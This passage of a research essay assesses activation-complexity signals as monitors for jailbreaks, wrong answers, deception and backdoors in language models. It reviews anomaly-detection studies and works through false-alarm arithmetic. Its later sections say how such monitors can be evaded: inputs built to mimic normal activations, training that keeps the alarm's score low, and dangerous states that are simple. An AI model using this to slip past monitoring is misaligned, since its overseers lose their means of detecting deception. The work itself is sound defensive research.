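The small model's results for other kinds of writing are a bigger problem. Shakespeare had an average score of 600.4, higher than both clean stories (527.9) and stories with half their words mistyped (568.7). The score measures how unfamiliar a text is, and plenty of unfamiliar text is harmless.

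Suresh and colleagues also tried nearly 10,000 jailbreak prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, of which 46% worked. The successful ones had more active features at the last token of the prompt. A classifier that used only the number of extra features distinguished successful from unsuccessful jailbreaks with 67.8% accuracy, compared with 54% for always guessing "unsuccessful". The comparison included no ordinary prompts, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier would raise false alarms in normal use.

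### Harder problems can look simpler

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, measured how much of an activation's squared length comes from its largest numbers. For example, the largest quarter of the numbers accounts for 9/12, or 75%, of the squared length of the vector (3, 1, 1, 1), but only 25% for (1, 1, 1, 1).

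Activations at the last token and last layer were more concentrated on a few numbers when maths problems were harder, multiple-choice questions had 20 options instead of 10, the prompt contradicted what the model had learned, or the context was longer. Flagging widely spread activations as suspiciously complex would therefore pick out the easy problems.

The two results are compatible. Suresh and colleagues counted dictionary features, mostly in middle layers, whereas Jin and colleagues looked at the raw numbers in the final layer. A vector with only a few large numbers can still take many features to describe. But whether a rise or a fall is the warning sign evidently depends on the measure and the layer.

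Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that the effect is noisy for single examples. On 10,000 maths problems, the p-values for the correlation with difficulty were below 10⁻¹¹⁹, but with so many problems, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce such a p-value. Difficulty would then account for only 5% of the variance.

### What the dictionary leaves unexplained

Reconstruction error can flag an unusually complex internal state only if it reflects something about the activation and not just the quirks of one dictionary. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that it largely does. In public autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, larger dictionaries mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. A linear probe on the activation could predict 70% to 95% of the variance in the size of the error. Predicting it from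 the token's identity worked much worse, so the error doesn't depend only on which token is being processed.

They also divided the error into a part that a linear map can predict from the activation and a part that it can't. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, with the number of active features held about equal. Some unexplained error is therefore normal at every token, and a large dictionary won't remove it. An alarm would have to respond only to error above that normal level.

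The predictability of the error's size also limits what the alarm can add to a linear probe. If a linear function of the activation gives most of the information about that size, a probe trained to detect deception, for example, can already use that information where it helps.

### Local dimension and wrong answers

Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, used the activation at the last token of an answer to predict whether the answer was correct. They compared it with the activations of other answers. If $Q_j$ is the distance to the $j$-th nearest of $T$ neighbours, the basic estimate is

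$m = \left(\dfrac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\log\dfrac{Q_T}{Q_j}\right)^{-1}$

As in TwoNN, nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension. Three neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4 give an estimate of about 1, while distances of 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 13. Yin and colleagues used 500 neighbours and corrected for uneven density. They expected wrong answers to have higher dimensions, because such answers mix patterns from human text with patterns from the model's own output.

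One test used Llama-2 models and 2,000 questions from each of four collections. Without example questions in the prompt, local dimension had an average AUROC of 0.746 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, had 0.694, and a classifier trained on the activations had 0.614. But local dimension could lose its lead when the prompt included five examples. In that setting, on HotpotQA, where questions require several facts, semantic entropy scored 0.781 for the 13-billion-parameter model and local dimension scored 0.769.

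Yin and colleagues found that correct answers to trivia questions had a dimension of about 8.7 and wrong ones 12.0. In CoQA, a collection of questions about a passage, correct answers had 14.0 and wrong ones 16.1. A threshold of 11 would therefore flag the typical wrong trivia answer, but also the typical correct answer about a passage. The estimates ranged from about 6 to 30 depending on how many neighbours were used. When the researchers trained a model to follow instructions, its accuracy and dimensions both tended to rise, so a higher dimension can also accompany better answers.

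Later work extends the idea. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports unusually high local dimensions in images that image generators get wrong. *D-Score* (2026) computes a related signal from all of a model's activations on a text. Its hypothesis is that a model processing an unsupported claim may have to represent both the claim and, more weakly, the possibility that it is false.

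### Garbled descriptions

Natural language autoencoders offer another possible warning sign. In a small 2026 experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered school maths problems, and a verbaliser described its activations around the final answer. Some descriptions broke down into repetition, meaningless tokens or blocks of emoji, but only when the model's answer was wrong. Activations from wrong answers also had about 30% higher reconstruction error, and their descriptions varied more in length.

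One explanation for the garbled descriptions is that the model was in an unusual state that the verbaliser had not learned to describe well. But the model's wrong solutions might themselves have been repetitive or badly formatted, which would also make the descriptions garbled. Wrong answers also come mostly from hard problems. One could control for both by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem and excluding any garbled solutions.

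Even if the result holds up, we can infer little from it about how many wrong answers such an alarm would catch, because garbling could occur only for wrong answers and still be absent from most of them. A wrong sum is also an honest mistake. When a model deliberately misleads someone, the verbaliser may describe its state fluently, in which case the alarm would miss it.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

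The researcher Paul Christiano proposed a broader version of the idea, called mechanistic anomaly detection. The aim is to notice when a model reaches its output by an unusual internal process, without knowing beforehand what that process is.

The research organisation EleutherAI tested this on models that answered as well as they could when a prompt began with "Alice" but followed an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". The researchers gave a detector only trusted Alice examples, then tested whether it could recognise the Bob behaviour. According to EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, a simple technique achieved an average AUROC of 0.95.

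That task was too easy, because a detector could succeed by responding to the name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used 16 names for each character, with different names in the trusted examples and the test. The test questions were also harder than the trusted ones. With these changes, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral 7B and 0.741 for Llama 3.1 8B.

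Another method used a TopK autoencoder on Llama and counted the active features that had never been active in the trusted examples. It scored 0.737, almost the same as the Mahalanobis distance, and the two methods' results had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers. Using the autoencoder's features seems to have added nothing over a simple distance between activations.

Detection performance varied widely between tasks. On Llama, the average score over all detectors was around 0.9 or higher for arithmetic, but 0.49 for questions about city populations and 0.53 for judging sentiment. The model had learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on both of the low-scoring tasks, so there was a difference to detect. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* called the results discouraging and said the team would give this work lower priority. EleutherAI's earlier *Mechanistic anomaly detection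 research update* had reported that evaluating whole batches of examples worked better than evaluating them one at a time, which makes an alarm on single tokens less promising.

A more successful method compares the test input with trusted examples instead of measuring complexity. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a model's parameters. After each change, they measure how strongly the model still prefers its original answer to the test input and how well it does on the trusted examples. If the two rise and fall together, the test answer probably relies on the same mechanisms as the trusted ones. If they don't, the method flags the input. It detected several kinds of backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger in the input sets off) in language models with an AUROC of at least 0.98, even when attackers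 had disguised the backdoor's activations. Its drawback is that the model has to run with many sets of parameters.

### Comparing a token with its own kind

A raw complexity score can be high for many harmless reasons, such as a rare word or, for some tools, a comma. Gao and colleagues found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, and suspect that the activations at those tokens contain more features. In *Gemma Scope*, the reconstruction error rises from almost zero over the first few tokens and then levels off or falls slightly, depending on the part of the model. A dictionary trained mostly on English should describe Welsh badly, so Welsh speakers would set off an alarm based on this score more often than English speakers.

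The natural remedy is to compare each token with others of the same kind, at a similar position and in the same language. If tokens in group $g$ have an average score $\mu_g$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_g$, the adjusted score is

$\dfrac{c - \mu_g}{\sigma_g}$

where $c$ is the token's own score. Suppose a comma at position 500 has 60 active features, and commas around there average 40 with a standard deviation of 8. A rare surname nearby has 90 features, and similar names average 85 with a standard deviation of 15. The raw count ranks the surname first. After the adjustment, the comma is 2.5 standard deviations above its group and the surname only 0.3.

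Many tokens are too rare to have a group of their own. For those, one could predict the score from the token's frequency, position and language, and flag tokens that score far above the prediction. Dooms and Wilhelm's table of per-token vectors makes a similar adjustment before the count.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) detect unfamiliar kinds of images by comparing an image's active features with the average for the class that the image model predicts. An image that the model classifies as a particular breed of dog should activate the usual features for that breed. On a vision transformer, the method averaged an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. Their autoencoders activate the same number of features for every image, so the signal comes only from which features are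 active and how strongly.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) builds a baseline for every prompt by training a second model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, which contain no triggers. The two models should then differ very little on ordinary text, whether simple or complex, and differ a lot where the suspect model does something the second model had no chance to learn.

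### A hundred tokens in a million

Suppose a monitor reads a million tokens, of which 100 are of interest. It flags the 10,000 tokens with the highest scores and catches 90 of the 100. The other 9,910 flags, or 99.1%, are false alarms. For half the flags to be correct while the monitor still catches those 90, it could flag only 90 of the 999,900 ordinary tokens, or about one in 11,000.

Real alarms would probably do much worse. If the scores of ordinary and interesting tokens follow normal distributions of equal width, an alarm needs an AUROC of about 0.995 to catch 90% of the interesting tokens at this threshold. An alarm with an AUROC of 0.815, the figure for the passages with 20% of their words mistyped, would catch about 15 of the 100 interesting tokens.

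Detection improves if the tokens of interest come in groups, as when a lie extends over a whole sentence, because the monitor can then average the scores in a window. Comparing each token only with others of the same type should also help, by removing false alarms with known causes.

### A dangerous state may be simple

There is a deeper objection, which better statistics can't fix. To find dangerous states by their complexity, we have to assume four things:

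1. *A dangerous state contains more than a harmless one at a similar token.*
2. *The chosen measure rises with the additional content.*
3. *Few harmless states score as high.*
4. *Neither an attacker nor the model's training keeps the score low.*

Some dangerous states plausibly contain more information than usual, for example when a model has to keep track of both the truth and a lie. But a backdoor may need only one additional feature, for the presence of the trigger, and then replace a complicated decision with a simple one. Bob's unreliable rule could easily take less processing than Alice's correct answer. Explaining a tax law honestly probably involves more features than agreeing with a user's false claim.

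Even if a dangerous state contains more information, the measure may not rise. *Watch the Weights* (2025) points out that a dictionary has no feature for a backdoor unless its training data include enough examples of the backdoor at work. Without such a feature, the extra information might appear as reconstruction error, but existing features can also represent part of it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder for an image model whose training data contained no pictures of tench, a kind of fish. A combination of features learned from other images still detected tench with an F1 of 0.80.

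Shakespeare's high score is a clear counterexample to the assumption that harmless states rarely score high. Keenan and colleagues note that attackers can design inputs that cause harmful behaviour while imitating normal activations, which would keep the score low. A developer might accidentally produce the same result by penalising a model during training for setting off the alarm.

Despite these problems, complexity can still help select which tokens to examine more closely, and that examination can determine whether they are of interest. In the example with a million tokens, only 0.9% of the flagged tokens are of interest, but that is 90 times the share among all tokens. A natural language autoencoder would need to describe only 10,000 activations instead of a million.

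This is a good reply, but it depends on a weaker form of the first assumption, that interesting states are more common among complex activations than among others. If complexity and danger are unrelated, the top 1% will contain about one of the 100 interesting tokens, as a random 1% would. If dangerous states are simpler than average, it will contain even fewer. So far, the evidence links these signals to typos, scrambled text, wrong answers and, weakly, successful jailbreaks, but not to deception or hidden goals.

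### Does complexity add anything to a trained probe?

A complexity alarm is worth running only if it finds something that cheaper monitors miss. To find out, one could proceed as follows:

1. Train a probe on some kinds of misbehaviour, such as lies about facts, and keep other kinds, such as obeying hidden instructions, for the test.
2. Build a second detector that combines the probe's score with the complexity scores, adjusted for the kind of token and its position.
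3. Let both detectors flag the same number of tokens, and compare how many real cases each one finds.
4. Repeat the comparison after shuffling the complexity scores among tokens of the same kind and similar position.

If the combined detector finds more cases than the probe, but no longer does after the shuffle, then complexity improves detection. The comparison should also include a detector that combines the probe with the Mahalanobis distance, because Johnston and colleagues got nearly identical results from that distance and from counting new features.

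Keeping some kinds of misbehaviour out of the probe's training data is essential, because complexity scores may help more on unfamiliar kinds. On familiar kinds, the probe already has labelled examples and, as Engels and colleagues' results imply, access to most of the information in the reconstruction error. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) compared probes and autoencoder features at recognising whether a question has an answer, and the results varied greatly between unfamiliar collections of questions. Combining more features helped on familiar questions, but on unfamiliar ones it did no better than the best single feature. Adding complexity scores to a probe could likewise help only on familiar kinds of misbehaviour.
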